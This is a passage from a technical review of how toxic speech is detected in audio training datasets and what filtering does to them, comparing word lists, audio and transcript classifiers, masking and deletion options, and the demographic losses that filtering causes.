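Most languages have fewer screening tools than English. *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, which merges word lists from around the web, has 12,996 entries for English, 71 for Amharic and 11 for Tetum, a language of East Timor. The English list is long partly because it includes spellings people use to get past filters, which don't matter in speech. Even so, 11 entries can't cover much, and the compilers say native speakers still need to review the lists.

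Costa-jussà and colleagues point out that translated lists can contain translation errors and concepts that make sense mainly in English. Matching whole words also requires knowing where words begin and end. The researchers excluded 27 languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Thai, because splitting the text at spaces and punctuation did not separate the words properly.

These weaknesses show in the *MuTox* results for ETOX:

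| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Finnish | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Polish | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Swahili | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Hindi | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Mandarin | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Urdu | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The high recall for Finnish and Polish overstates ETOX's performance, because the researchers had used ETOX to choose many of the clips in languages other than English and Spanish. The low precision means more than eight in ten flags were wrong. In Mandarin and Urdu, ETOX did not correctly flag a single toxic clip. Written Mandarin has no spaces between words, which may explain the result in that language.

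The problem in Urdu was probably the word list rather than the recogniser. *MuTox* also tested a trained classifier on the Whisper transcripts, which found 92 per cent of the toxic Urdu clips, although about seven in ten of its flags were wrong at that setting. The transcripts evidently contained useful information that the word list missed. A developer who used only ETOX might have concluded that the Urdu recordings contained no toxic speech.

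In other languages the recogniser may be the weak point. *MOSEL* (2024), which presents 950,000 hours of speech for training models in European Union languages, reports that Whisper large-v3 has a word error rate on Common Voice of 9.0 per cent for Czech and 14.3 per cent for Bulgarian. Common Voice contains carefully read speech, which is easier to transcribe than conversation.

### Whether language models judge context better

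A large language model can use the context of a whole transcript, so it should easily identify "bitch" as innocent in an article about dog breeding. It would probably also identify "a little bitch towel" as a transcription error, which most models could not do in 2022. But there are few direct tests of current models on speech transcripts.

In 2024, Arnett and colleagues compared three models' toxicity scores with human ratings of just 15 passages. Claude 3 Haiku was often too severe, GPT-3.5 was often too lenient, and Llama 3.1 came closest to the human ratings. Adding examples to the instructions tended to raise the scores, even when higher scores weren't warranted. All the models were very sensitive to descriptions of violence, so they could still wrongly flag a news report or a war memoir. Far more capable models have since replaced all three, so these results are weak evidence of what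 the new ones can do.

In text experiments by Gligorić and colleagues and by Chance and Chang, instructions helped models more with quoted language than with reclaimed slurs. Reclaimed slurs are also hard to judge in transcripts of speech, because transcripts usually don't record who is speaking or in what tone.

Running a large language model on every transcript is also expensive, so a developer might run a cheaper classifier first and send only the flagged clips to the language model. With the low threshold in the earlier example, the classifier would flag 19 objectionable hours and 147 acceptable ones. If the language model kept 95 per cent of the correct flags and removed 90 per cent of the false ones, about 18 objectionable and 15 acceptable hours would remain flagged. This would catch more objectionable speech than the medium threshold and wrongly flag less acceptable speech, but the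 language model would have to be that accurate on the hardest clips in the collection.

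## Finding hostility in the sound of the voice

A transcript of "I'm going to kill you" looks the same whether a man is threatening a stranger or joking with his sister. Most people who heard both recordings would tell them apart at once. The man who is joking talks fast, his pitch jumps about and he starts laughing before he finishes. The man making the threat may speak slowly and quietly, stressing every word. Transcripts usually leave out all of these cues, including the laugh, so a cascade gives both recordings the same score.

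An audio classifier works from the recording itself, with or without a transcript. *Voice Toxicity Detection Using Multi-task Learning* (Nandwana, He and colleagues, 2024) explains that toxicity in voice chat depends on volume and tone as well as words. A friendly delivery can show that violent words are a joke, and a menacing one can turn a polite sentence into a threat. Much of the research aims to detect menacing speech, but recognising jokes matters more for keeping authentic speech.

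Tone can mislead too. People sometimes laugh while they bully someone, and a voice may be loud only because the speaker is close to the microphone.

### The MuTox classifier

*MuTox* uses its labelled clips to train a detector of the same name. An encoder named SONAR first turns a clip or a written sentence into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. SONAR is designed to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, whatever the language and whether they are spoken or written.

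Three feed-forward layers then turn the vector into a toxicity score. The first layer takes in 1,024 numbers, the second 512 and the third 128. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to bring the scores closer to the annotators' labels. The three layers have only about 600,000 weights because SONAR does most of the processing.

This design makes it easy to add languages. A version trained only on English and Spanish had an average AUC of 0.77 (guessing gives 0.5) on audio in the other languages. But an encoder built around meaning may give the joke and the threat nearly the same vector. The classifier's scores for audio and transcripts had a correlation of 0.79, so it probably relies largely on the words even when it works from sound.

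*MuTox* describes the classifier as "on par" with the best cascades, which is fair on average. The AUC was 0.79 from audio and 0.80 when the same classifier scored Whisper transcripts, but the gap varies by language. In English, the AUC was 0.63 from audio, 0.75 from transcripts and 0.71 for Detoxify, the classifier trained on written comments. Audio also did worse in Greek (0.68 against 0.79 from transcripts), but better in Dutch (0.87 against 0.76) and Mandarin (0.78 against 0.74).

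The gap in English is wider when the detectors are compared at the same precision. With four in ten flags correct, the classifier found 23 per cent of the toxic clips from audio and 67 per cent from transcripts. ETOX, the simple word list, found 31 per cent, which is more than the classifier found from audio.

*MuTox* also reports that its classifier doubled ETOX's average F1 score, from 0.19 to 0.38. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

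F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only when both are high. But the doubled score comes from the version that uses transcripts, so it doesn't show that analyzing the audio helps.

The test clips may have put audio at a disadvantage, because the text detectors that helped select them would usually miss a polite sentence said in a menacing tone. The researchers acknowledge that this selection method may have biased the dataset towards toxic words.

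### Four detectors compared

Text detectors often treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of abuse, because many of the comments they learned from mention minorities to attack them. Bell and colleagues used their relabelled *MuTox* clips to test whether access to audio reduces these mistakes. They compared ETOX, Detoxify, MuTox with both audio and transcript, and MuTox-ASR, a version of MuTox that receives only the transcript.

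They set the thresholds separately for English and Spanish, using other clips, so that each detector would be about as precise as ETOX. Then they ran all four on the relabelled clips. The ambiguous clips in the table are the 48 that the annotators left undecided.

| Detector | Training data | What it judges | False positive rate | When a clip mentions a group | Flags ambiguous clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
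| ETOX | None (word list) | Transcript | High | Rate rises | Yes |
| Detoxify | Text | Transcript | Low | Rate falls | No |
| MuTox-ASR | Text and speech | Transcript | High | Rate rises | Yes |
| MuTox | Text and speech | Audio and transcript | Low | Rate falls | No |

Comparing MuTox with MuTox-ASR is most useful because the two had the same training and differ only in that MuTox receives the audio. MuTox-ASR wrongly flagged clips that mention women more often than clips that mention no group, while MuTox did so less often. Mentions of Muslims raised MuTox-ASR's false positive rate, but MuTox wrongly flagged none of those clips. Both detectors made more mistakes on clips that mention Black people and, unexpectedly, more still on clips that mention white people, though the increases were smaller with audio.

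Bell and colleagues suggest that a detector trained partly on speech may fall back on group names when it has no audio to judge.

When the researchers replaced the automatic transcripts with corrected ones, the text-based detectors' F1 scores improved, but their false positive rates on clips that mention groups barely changed. Transcription errors were therefore not the main cause of these false positives, and a better recogniser would not have fixed the problem in English or Spanish. It might help more in languages where recognisers make more errors.

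The case for audio is weaker than it looks from the table. MuTox had the lowest F1 score of the four detectors but markedly higher precision than MuTox-ASR, despite the attempt to equalise their precision, so it must have missed more of the toxic clips. A detector that flags fewer clips will usually produce fewer false positives, which could explain part of the overall difference between the two. It doesn't easily explain why group mentions raised MuTox-ASR's false positive rate and lowered MuTox's. But Detoxify, which used no audio, also had a low false positive rate that fell when clips mentioned groups, so switching to a different text classifier might work as well as adding audio.

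The samples are also small. A detector that flags none of 48 ambiguous clips could still have a true flag rate of about 6 per cent, and some of the groups probably appear in only a few clips. Bell and colleagues ran no significance tests and call the work exploratory. They also examined the groups that speakers talked about, not the groups speakers belonged to, so a low error rate on clips about Black people doesn't show that the detector treats Black speakers fairly.

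### Hostile delivery in ToxiAlert-Bench

ToxiAlert-Bench, the English dataset from Ba and colleagues, labels hostile words and hostile delivery separately, so it can be used to test whether a detector recognises tone. The researchers trained their own detector, ToxiAlert, on 70 per cent of the clips and tested it on 20 per cent. ToxiAlert uses wav2vec 2.0, an encoder that learns from raw audio. One output estimates whether the harm is in the words, the delivery or both, and another assigns one of seven toxic categories or "safe".

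ToxiAlert chose the right category for 80 per cent of the test clips, compared with 71 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. Without the output for words and delivery, ToxiAlert's accuracy fell to 75 per cent, so learning to separate the two seems to help.

The models differed most on tone. When only the delivery was toxic, ToxiAlert correctly classified 92 per cent of the sarcastic clips and 98 per cent of both the frightening and the sexual ones. Its F1 score for detecting toxic delivery was 83 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for Gemini and 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o Audio, which almost never labelled the voice as the source of harm. Neither general-purpose model had been trained on these labels, and newer ones may do better.

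But of the 6,728 clips labelled as toxic in delivery alone, only 320 are recordings of people, 26 of them sexual. The other 6,408 are synthetic. The researchers made them with a commercial system that offers a range of character voices, and chose characters likely to sound toxic. They added the same number of harmless synthetic clips so that ToxiAlert couldn't succeed by treating every artificial voice as toxic. It may still have learned how this system's sinister characters talk, which could be quite different from how angry people talk.

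Ba and colleagues also tested a simpler toxic-or-safe version on 2,035 clips from DeToxy-B, another English dataset. It flagged 81 per cent of the toxic clips, and its balanced accuracy was 72 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of toxic clips flagged and the share of harmless clips passed, so this version must have passed about 64 per cent of the harmless clips, a false positive rate of about 36 per cent. By the same calculation, GPT-4o Audio's false positive rate was about 10 per cent, but it flagged only 49 per cent of the toxic clips.

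DeToxy-B's labels depend only on the words, so some of the clips counted as mistakes may have had a hostile tone. Even so, a developer who deleted everything ToxiAlert flagged could lose about a third of the acceptable speech in a collection like this.

### Mandarin recordings in ToxicTone

ToxicTone, from Luo and colleagues, uses real recordings from the web. The researchers cut the recordings into about 770,000 clips, transcribed them and kept those that a text classifier scored above 0.75 for toxicity, along with 600 that matched a list of sexual words. Annotators listened to the resulting 52,062 clips and judged 35,335 of them harmless.

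So people who listened to the clips picked out by the text filters found about two thirds of them acceptable. A friendly tone may have made some of these clips acceptable, while in others the transcript may have been wrong or the classifier may have misclassified the words. Like *MuTox*, the dataset probably contains few polite sentences spoken with menace, because the text filters would have excluded most of them.

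Luo and colleagues trained classifiers on several kinds of input, including features from XLS-R, an encoder trained on raw speech in many languages, and Emotion2Vec+, an encoder designed to capture emotion.

| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion2Vec+ | 57% | 41% | 48% |
| Audio through SONAR | 58% | 50% | 54% |
| Transcript through SONAR | 56% | 59% | 57% |
| Audio through XLS-R | 59% | 63% | 61% |
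| Transcript and Emotion2Vec+ | 56% | 70% | 62% |
| Transcript, Emotion2Vec+ and XLS-R | 65% | 63% | 64% |

This is better evidence than ToxiAlert-Bench that delivery carries useful information, because the voices are real. Emotion alone was a poor guide, but adding it to the transcript raised recall from 59 to 70 per cent with almost no change in precision. The gain is modest, though, and the best combination still wrongly flagged roughly 16 per cent of the harmless clips, judging from its precision and recall.

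A word list again beat an audio classifier on these recordings. ETOX had an F1 score of 51 per cent, against only 29 per cent for the existing MuTox classifier. Neither had been trained on ToxicTone, so comparing them with the classifiers in the table is somewhat unfair.

The researchers also trained separate classifiers to identify the source of the toxicity. The combination of transcript, emotion and XLS-R worked best for angry and sarcastic tones. Threatening tones were harder to detect, perhaps because there were only about 560 examples. The transcript alone gave the best result for them, so the classifier may have been recognising threatening words instead of a threatening voice.

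### An audio classifier in use

Roblox, an online gaming platform, uses an audio classifier to moderate voice chat and has released it for others to use. For the 2026 version, Roblox (2026) used 250,000 hours of speech labelled by software and 29,000 hours labelled by people. The classifier finds 61 per cent of abusive speech at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, averaged across languages weighted by their use on the platform.

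If a developer could match those rates on 1,000 hours of recordings, 20 of them objectionable, the classifier would correctly flag about 12 hours and wrongly flag about 10. That is slightly better than the result at the high threshold in the earlier cascade example. But podcasts and family conversations differ from gaming chat, so the rates might not be the same for them.

An audio classifier can also inherit the weaknesses of a cascade if a cascade labels its training data. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) describes software that labelled the data for an earlier version of its audio classifier by cutting conversations at silences, transcribing the pieces and classifying the text. If the text classifier mistook a joke for abuse, the audio classifier would have learned that mistake. The human labels could correct some of these errors.

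Roblox's description of its 2026 model, *voice safety classifier v3*, gives results for each language at a threshold that produces a 1 per cent false positive rate in that language. The rate could still be much higher for some English speakers than the average for all of them.

### When ordinary voices sound aggressive

An anger detector may also react to excitement, pain or an unusual voice. Kao and Gillum's *Methodology*, published by the news organisation ProPublica, describes a test of a microphone sold to schools to detect aggression. The device analysed the sound, including pitch and roughness, but not the words.

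The journalists recorded 40 students aged 15 to 18 at two American high schools. The journalists observed no aggression during about two hours of group games, but the device raised 565 false alarms. Screams and shouts caused 402 of them, loud discussion 75, laughter 43 and cheering 42.

They also recorded students in pairs acting out fear, frustration and anger. The device reacted to 30 of 65 aggressive screams or shouts (46%) and 17 of 50 non-aggressive ones (34%), so it reacted only a little more often when the sound was aggressive. It also reacted to 16 of 54 laughs and 4 of 11 coughs, but missed anger expressed quietly.

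Normal speech triggered the device 27 times, and in the paired recordings, every speaking voice that triggered it was a girl's. Kao and Gillum found that high pitch and vocal strain tended to set it off, which may explain the pattern. The sample was small, and two girls whose voices regularly triggered the device may account for much of this result. The test also dates from 2019, and the device couldn't use words to correct its mistakes. Still, a filter that made the same mistakes would remove laughter and excited talk, which a synthetic voice needs to sound natural.

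No published study seems to have measured how a speech toxicity detector's rate of false flags varies with the speaker's dialect, gender or disability. *MuTox* did not test for such biases, and Bell and colleagues looked only at the groups that speakers mentioned. The closest evidence comes from emotion recognition software.

*Emo-bias* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined gender differences in 96 emotion recognisers trained on six datasets. Overall scores were slightly higher for women than for men, but the gaps for individual emotions were much larger. In recognisers trained on one collection of Mandarin podcasts, the F1 score for women was about 25 points lower for neutral speech and about 29 points higher for happy speech. In an English podcast collection, the largest gap in women's favour was for anger, at roughly 8 to 10 points for most models.

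Those gaps don't show whether the software mislabels calm women as angry, because F1 combines missed emotions with false alarms. Lin and colleagues found that the gaps partly followed differences in how often men and women expressed each emotion in the training data, especially in acted recordings. If most angry voices in a dataset are men's, a detector may learn to associate anger with men.

The evidence on disability is more limited. In *Design, construction and evaluation of emotional multimodal pathological speech database*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2023) recorded 39 Chinese speakers with dysarthria and 29 speakers without it. Dysarthria is poor control of the speech muscles, which can make speech slurred or strained. Software recognised happy, sad, angry and neutral speech with an average accuracy of 60 per cent for the speakers with dysarthria and 78 per cent for the others. It was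 therefore wrong nearly twice as often for the first group, but the averages don't show how many of the errors were false reports of anger.

The most relevant figures on dialect come from text. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion classifiers on 875 tweets. Labels for tweets with many features of African American English came from African American annotators fluent in the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60 per cent of these tweets, compared with 25 per cent of those in General American English. An audio classifier might do better, because it can detect a relaxed tone, or worse, if its training data contain few speakers of the dialect.

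Accent can also affect an audio classifier that uses a transcript, as MuTox did in Bell and colleagues' comparison. *CO-VADA* (2025) summarises earlier findings that speech recognition is less accurate for some accents and dialects, for children and older people, and for people with speech disorders. Transcription errors could affect the toxicity score.

Developers could measure these differences themselves by running a detector on harmless recordings from each group. They would need about 800 clips per group to distinguish a false positive rate of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent with reasonable confidence. At five seconds per clip, that is just over an hour of speech from each group, though it should come from many speakers.

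## What happens to a recording once it is flagged

Once a detector or an annotator has flagged a recording, the developer has to decide what to do with it. Suppose somebody locked out of the house says "Shit, I left my fucking keys inside", and a word list flags both swear words. The speaker is annoyed but insults nobody. The developer's choice determines what a model can learn from the sentence:

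| Option | Audio used in training | Text used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the clip | None | None |
| Delete the speaker | None from this clip or the speaker's others | None |
| Bleep the audio | "[bleep], I left my [bleep] keys inside" | "[masked], I left my [masked] keys inside" |
| Mask the transcript | The full sentence | "[masked], I left my [masked] keys inside" |
| Keep and tag | The full sentence | The full sentence, with a separate label such as "profanity, no target" |
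| Release separately | The full sentence, for approved users | The full sentence, for approved users |
| Use for some models only | The full sentence for a speech recogniser, none for a talking toy | The same |

### Deleting the clip or the speaker

Deleting the clip takes little effort and is certain to remove the flagged content, but it also removes five harmless words, the speaker's accent and the sound of ordinary annoyance. The larger the unit the developer deletes, the greater the loss.

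*Shimon the Rapper* (2020), which describes a robot that takes part in rap battles, gives an extreme example of how much deletion can remove. The robot's makers listed 28 words that they didn't want it to say. Deleting every song with a listed word cut their collection of lyrics from 25,000 songs to 7,000. They also considered removing single lines or verses, or substituting other words, but this spoiled the rhythm. In the end they kept all the lyrics and made the software discard any line it generated that contained a listed word.

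*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) describes a filter that screens written test data for offensive language and personal details. A single match removes the whole conversation, even if the match is only in a translation. The filter removed 15 of 750 scripted conversations (2 per cent) and 40 of 540 unscripted ones (7 per cent).

Deleting a speaker makes sense when somebody has recorded dozens of clips of racist abuse, as a few Common Voice users apparently did, but it is much too harsh as an automatic rule. English Common Voice has about 26 clips per speaker on average. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless clips, and its mistakes are independent, a speaker with 26 harmless clips has a 23 per cent chance of at least one false flag. For a speaker with 100 clips, the chance is 63 per cent, so the rule would mostly remove the volunteers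 who contributed the most. Excluding speakers for poor sound quality can also discard many recordings. *BLEEP* lost 865 recordings by excluding nine speakers, and only 109 because they failed individually.

### Bleeping the audio

A developer can hide the swear words in a flagged recording and keep the rest. *Exploratory Evaluation of Speech Content Masking* (2024) describes several methods, including covering the word with a beep or a burst of noise, cutting it out, and playing it backwards. All of them can change the structure of the sentence, which may cause a speech recogniser to make mistakes in the rest of it. The software also needs the exact start and end times of each word, or it will leave part of a swear word audible or cover part of a neighbouring word.

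A recogniser trained only on bleeped recordings gets no examples of the hidden words. The closest evidence comes from privacy research. *Using Text Injection to Improve Recognition of Personal Identifiers in Speech* (2023) examines recordings in which names, dates and other personal details are replaced with silence and removed from the transcripts. Recognisers trained on such data make more errors on these details than on the surrounding speech. Adding invented text with similar details to the training improved recall by 8 per cent for names and 13 per cent for dates.

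Swear words would probably be affected in the same way, but they may be easier to restore than names because only a few are common. A modest number of uncensored recordings might be enough. Bleeping is a poor choice for training a synthetic voice because the model could learn to produce the bleep.

### When the text hides a word that the audio keeps

Masking a word only in the transcript leaves the recording intact but teaches the model to transcribe the word incorrectly. If the speaker says "fucking" and the transcript has asterisks, the training software counts the correct word as an error and adjusts the model to write asterisks instead. If the transcript leaves the word out without a mark, the model learns to skip it.

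Several commercial services produce transcripts of this kind. DeepL Voice, a live transcription and translation service, replaces profanity with asterisks in its transcripts and captions but leaves the audio unchanged. According to DeepL, neither users nor administrators can turn this off. The filter also masks some harmless speech, because the recogniser may mistake a name or technical term for something offensive. It sometimes masks neighbouring words too, especially in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words.

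Other services give customers a choice:

- YouTube's automatic captions show a pair of brackets around a blank in place of "potentially inappropriate words". YouTube's *Use automatic captioning* explains that this is the default, that creators can switch it off, and that it doesn't affect the audio or captions edited by hand.
- Google's transcription service has an optional filter that keeps the first letter of a profane word and replaces the rest with asterisks, according to Google Cloud's *Enable the profanity filter*.
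- Microsoft's speech service can mask profanity, remove it or leave it as it is, as Vasavi explained to a customer on the company's help forum.

Deepgram, another transcription company, took the more troublesome approach of replacing profanity with similar-sounding words, so the flagged sentence might have become "Ship, I left my ducking keys inside". Its optional filter switched to asterisks in December 2024, according to Deepgram's *Enhanced Profanity Filtering System* (2024). The company extended the asterisks to its multilingual models in May 2026, according to its *Profanity Filtering Now Supported for All Multilingual Models; Korean Spacing Improvements* (2026).

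Filters that mask profanity in automatic transcripts are meant for people who read the text, and they do those readers no lasting harm. But developers often use machine transcripts as training labels because human transcription is expensive, and some very large speech datasets include YouTube's automatic subtitles. A recogniser trained on masked captions could learn to censor speech even though nobody decided it should. How often this has happened is unknown.

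When a transcription filter replaces profanity with asterisks or empty brackets, a developer can search for those masks and transcribe the clips again with the filter off. A similar-sounding substitute such as "ducking" is much worse, because it is a real word and a search for masks would miss it. The model would then learn the wrong spelling for a word it could otherwise have recognised.

Another remedy is to treat the hidden word as unknown. *Star Temporal Classification* (2022) introduced a training method in which a wildcard can stand for any number of missing words anywhere in a transcript. The recogniser can then write "fucking" where the transcript has a gap without the training software treating it as a plain mistake. Using the wildcard carries a penalty, to stop the model from ignoring the transcript altogether. The penalty starts high and falls during training, as *RNN-Transducer-based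 Losses for Speech Recognition on Noisy Targets* (2025) explains.

The method kept error rates low with up to 70 per cent of the transcript missing. In those tests, though, a word missing from one transcript could appear in another, whereas a profanity filter hides the same words every time. The wildcard would stop the recogniser from learning the mask, but it would still need some uncensored transcripts to learn how to spell those words.

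*A Training Criterion with Token-Level Tolerance to Transcription Ambiguity* (2026) applies wildcards to pieces of words, so that a model can ignore a doubtful piece and still learn from the rest. The method was designed for differences in spelling and pronunciation, but it might also suit masks that keep a word's first letter.

### A recogniser trained to mask hate speech

In *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models*, Oshima, Hosoda and Iiguni (2026) combined part of a speech recogniser with a language model and trained the system to transcribe speech and replace hateful words with asterisks in a single step. They intended it mainly for live audio on social platforms.

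Labelled recordings of hate speech are scarce, so the researchers had a language model write sentences around hateful keywords and a synthetic voice read them out. They trained the main version on 1,683 sentences that five text classifiers had all judged hateful. The test sentences came from HateXplain, a collection of online posts, and were also read by a synthetic voice.

The recogniser masked 58.6 per cent of the words it should have masked, compared with 54.4 per cent for a cascade with the same improvements to its speech recognition. Training the recogniser on slightly less clear-cut examples before the most hateful ones raised its figure to 59.4 per cent, which still left about four in ten of those words unmasked.

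It also masked words it should have left alone, which Oshima and colleagues attribute partly to the language model generating false masks. The cascade had a slightly lower overall word error rate (25.8 per cent against 27.1). The masking score counts only the target words, so a model that replaced every word with asterisks would score 100 per cent.

These results come from about an hour of synthetic speech and could be quite different for real voices. A bigger worry is that all the training sentences were supposed to be hateful, so the model had almost no chance to learn that somebody might quote a slur or use a reclaimed one. A developer who used its output as training labels would pass on both the missed slurs and the unnecessary masks.

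### Losing clips to a mismatch filter

A masked transcript can also lead the developer to drop a clip later, when checking whether the audio and text match. In *CHILDES-Aligned*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) prepared recordings of children's conversations for training speech recognisers. They ran a recogniser on each clip, compared its output with the human transcript, and dropped the clip if either the extra words or the missing words exceeded 25 per cent of the transcript's word count.

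This is a sensible way to find badly cut clips and isn't aimed at swearing, but it can also discard clips whose transcripts have been masked. Software that prepares transcripts for comparison usually strips out punctuation, including asterisks, so the masked sentence about the keys would become "I left my keys inside", which is five words. A good recogniser would find all seven spoken words, and the two extra ones would make an insertion rate of 2 ÷ 5, or 40 per cent. The filter would discard the whole clip because the recogniser had correctly transcribed the masked words.

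By the same arithmetic, two masked words would disqualify any sentence of up to nine words, and one would disqualify any sentence of up to four. The clips that passed Zheng and colleagues' checks average about five words. These word limits follow from the rule and don't mean that the dataset lost any swearing, since the researchers were working with children's speech and human transcripts.

The form of the mask also matters. If the mask is kept as a word, such as "bleep", it counts as a substitution rather than a deletion, and the clip stays because this rule excludes substitutions. An uncensored transcript can also fail the check if the recogniser leaves out profanity. Here it would omit two of the seven words, a deletion rate of 29 per cent.

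Matsuura and Mimura (2026), in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, tested how strict a similar filter should be. They used 90,000 hours of Japanese speech from the internet and measured mismatches in characters. Results were best when they dropped clips with an error rate above a threshold between 20 and 40 per cent. Thresholds of 10 per cent or less left the cleanest labels but improved results less. They warn that strict filtering can remove speech that is correctly labelled but hard to recognise. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their dataset.

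If a developer applied such a filter to the masked English sentence, the two hidden words would produce an error rate of about 65 per cent, not counting spaces, which is well above the best thresholds. However, Matsuura and Mimura's checking model was trained on the same transcripts it checked. If a model learned from masked transcripts to omit swear words, its output might match the masked transcript, and the clip would then pass the filter.

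They trained the model on all the clips first and used the filtered subset only for further training, so the model had already learned something from the discarded clips. To lose less speech, developers could also check how many of the failing clips have masks in their transcripts, and repair those transcripts before running the filter.

### Swearing on one side of a translation

Speech translation models learn from pairs, such as an English recording and a French sentence with the same meaning. Meta's *SeamlessM4T* (2023) and its successor *Seamless* (2023) both describe a filter that counts the toxic items on each side, using a transcript in place of the audio. It removes a pair only if the counts differ by more than one, rather than whenever the pair contains a swear word.

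If the French translation keeps both swear words in the sentence about the keys, the difference is zero and the pair stays. It also stays if the translation keeps only one, because the difference is then one. If the translation drops both, the difference is two and the filter removes the pair. The filter can therefore miss one-sided swearing, and it can remove a pair with swearing on both sides, such as three items against one.

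*No Language Left Behind*, which used the same approach for text, explains that removing all toxicity would bias the data and leave the model unable to translate toxic words properly, even when the speaker means no harm. The researchers required a difference of several items because their detector was more precise when it found more than one item in a sentence.

Costa-jussà and colleagues compared filters of different strengths on written translations from English. They trained separate models for eight target languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately, and used ETOX to count toxicity in the output. Adding up their counts gives these results:

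| Training pairs removed | Toxicity found in the translations | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,080 | |
| Counts differ by more than one | 14,007 | −18% |
| Counts differ at all | 1,853 | −89% |
| Any toxicity on either side | 1,304 | −92% |

The weakest filter, which has the same threshold as the Seamless models, did little to reduce toxicity, which rose in three of the eight languages. Removing every pair with unequal toxicity worked almost as well as removing every pair with any toxicity, and it kept the pairs that were equally toxic on both sides. Translation quality hardly changed, except in French, where the unfiltered model did much worse than the others. The quality test contained almost no toxic language, though, so it doesn't show whether a model could still translate a swear word.

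Masking can cause errors in this filter too. If the English transcript masks both swear words but the French translation includes them, the counts differ by two, and the filter removes an accurate translation.

### Keeping, tagging and restricting

A developer who keeps the full recording and transcript can store the flag in a separate column. The flag doesn't affect training unless somebody uses it, for example to leave flagged clips out of a children's product. A vague flag such as "offensive" would group a clip of someone swearing about lost keys with a threat.

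The Catalan set from MDC Curators combines tagging with separate release. It came out on 24 March 2026 to help people build detectors. Its 770 Common Voice sentences are mostly bigotry, not casual swearing. The majority attack Muslims and Black people, particularly immigrants, and some attack immigrants from Latin America. Many seem to follow templates with a place name filled in.

The set contains text but no audio, so it could help train the second stage of a cascade but not a detector that relies on tone of voice. A classifier trained on it might also learn to associate the place names with hatred, unless the developer added harmless sentences about the same places. It would learn very little about profanity that isn't aimed at people, such as swearing at one's keys.

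The restrictions on the set are also weak. Its terms forbid using the sentences to generate offensive content, but volunteers had contributed them to Common Voice free of copyright restrictions, so anyone who already has them from there can ignore the new terms. Restricted access works better when it applies from the start, as it does for *BLEEP*.

Developers can also use flagged speech to train some models and leave it out of others. Luo and colleagues built their Mandarin detector from the flagged clips, while someone training a synthetic voice on the same collection might use only the unflagged ones. The collection can serve both purposes as long as nobody deletes the flagged clips.

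### Comparing the options

| Option | What it preserves | What it costs | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the clip | Nothing | All the harmless speech in the clip | Nothing |
| Delete the speaker | Nothing | All the speaker's other clips too | Nothing |
| Bleep the audio | The other words and most of the voice | Precise timing, and a model that may not recognise the word | Whatever listeners can guess |
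| Mask the transcript | All the sound | A recogniser that may learn to censor | The full recording to anyone who plays it |
| Keep and tag | Everything | Careful labelling | Everything to every user, unless they filter it |
| Release separately | Everything, for approved users | Reviewing requests and enforcing terms | Everything to approved users, and to others if it leaks |
| Use for some models only | Everything, where it is useful | Keeping several versions of the dataset | The speech to staff and the chosen models |

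Tagging is the best default for ordinary swearing because it is the easiest choice to reverse. A developer with good tags can still delete, bleep or mask the clips for a particular product, but can't recover speech that has been removed from the dataset. Masking only the transcript is the worst choice for training a recogniser, unless the recogniser is meant to censor what it transcribes.

Some recordings shouldn't stay in an open dataset, no matter how they are tagged. A threat against a named person, or sexual talk by a child in an old home video, can harm someone each time a stranger plays it. Someone developing a detector may have a good reason to keep the threat under strict access controls, but the child's recording should be deleted.

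## Whose speech is lost when data is filtered

A filter that deletes flagged recordings rarely removes the same share of everyone's speech. Some people swear more than others, and some use harmless words that a detector mistakes for abuse. To find out whether a group loses more speech than others, a developer needs to compare the group's removal rate with the rate for everyone else.

### How a group's share changes

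Suppose a group supplies a share *p* of a collection, and a filter removes a fraction *a* of the group's speech and a fraction *b* of everyone else's. The group's share of what remains is:

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

The top of the fraction is the group's remaining speech, and the bottom is all remaining speech. If *a* and *b* are equal, the group's share stays the same however much the filter removes.

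If the group supplies 100 hours of a 1,000-hour collection, *p* is 10 per cent. If the filter then removes 10 per cent of the group's speech and 2 per cent of everyone else's, the group loses speech at five times the rate of other people, but its share falls only to about 9.3 per cent. A developer who compared only the group's share before and after filtering would see little cause for concern.

The loss may not be spread evenly, though. People use most of their slang and swear words in casual talk, so a filter will find more to remove there than in careful speech, such as reading aloud. If 10 of the group's 100 hours are casual, the filter might do this:

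| Speech | Hours before | Hours removed | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's careful speech | 90 | 1 | 89 |
| The group's casual speech | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Everyone else's speech | 900 | 18 | 882 |

The group still has 9.3 per cent of the hours but has lost nine tenths of its casual speech. Counting speakers would not reveal this loss. If 100 people had each recorded an hour, including six minutes of casual talk, all 100 would still be in the dataset. To detect the loss, a developer has to compare removal rates by kind of speech as well as by group.

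These hours are invented. Most of the real figures come from written text.

### What the C4 block list removed

C4 is a large collection of web pages used to train language models. Its makers discarded every page that contained any word from a block list. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally meant to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes "porn", "sex", an anti-gay slur and a form of the n-word common in African American English.

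Deas and colleagues used software to find documents in African American English in C4, with and without the block list:

| Documents | Without the block list | With the block list | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Classed as African American English | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

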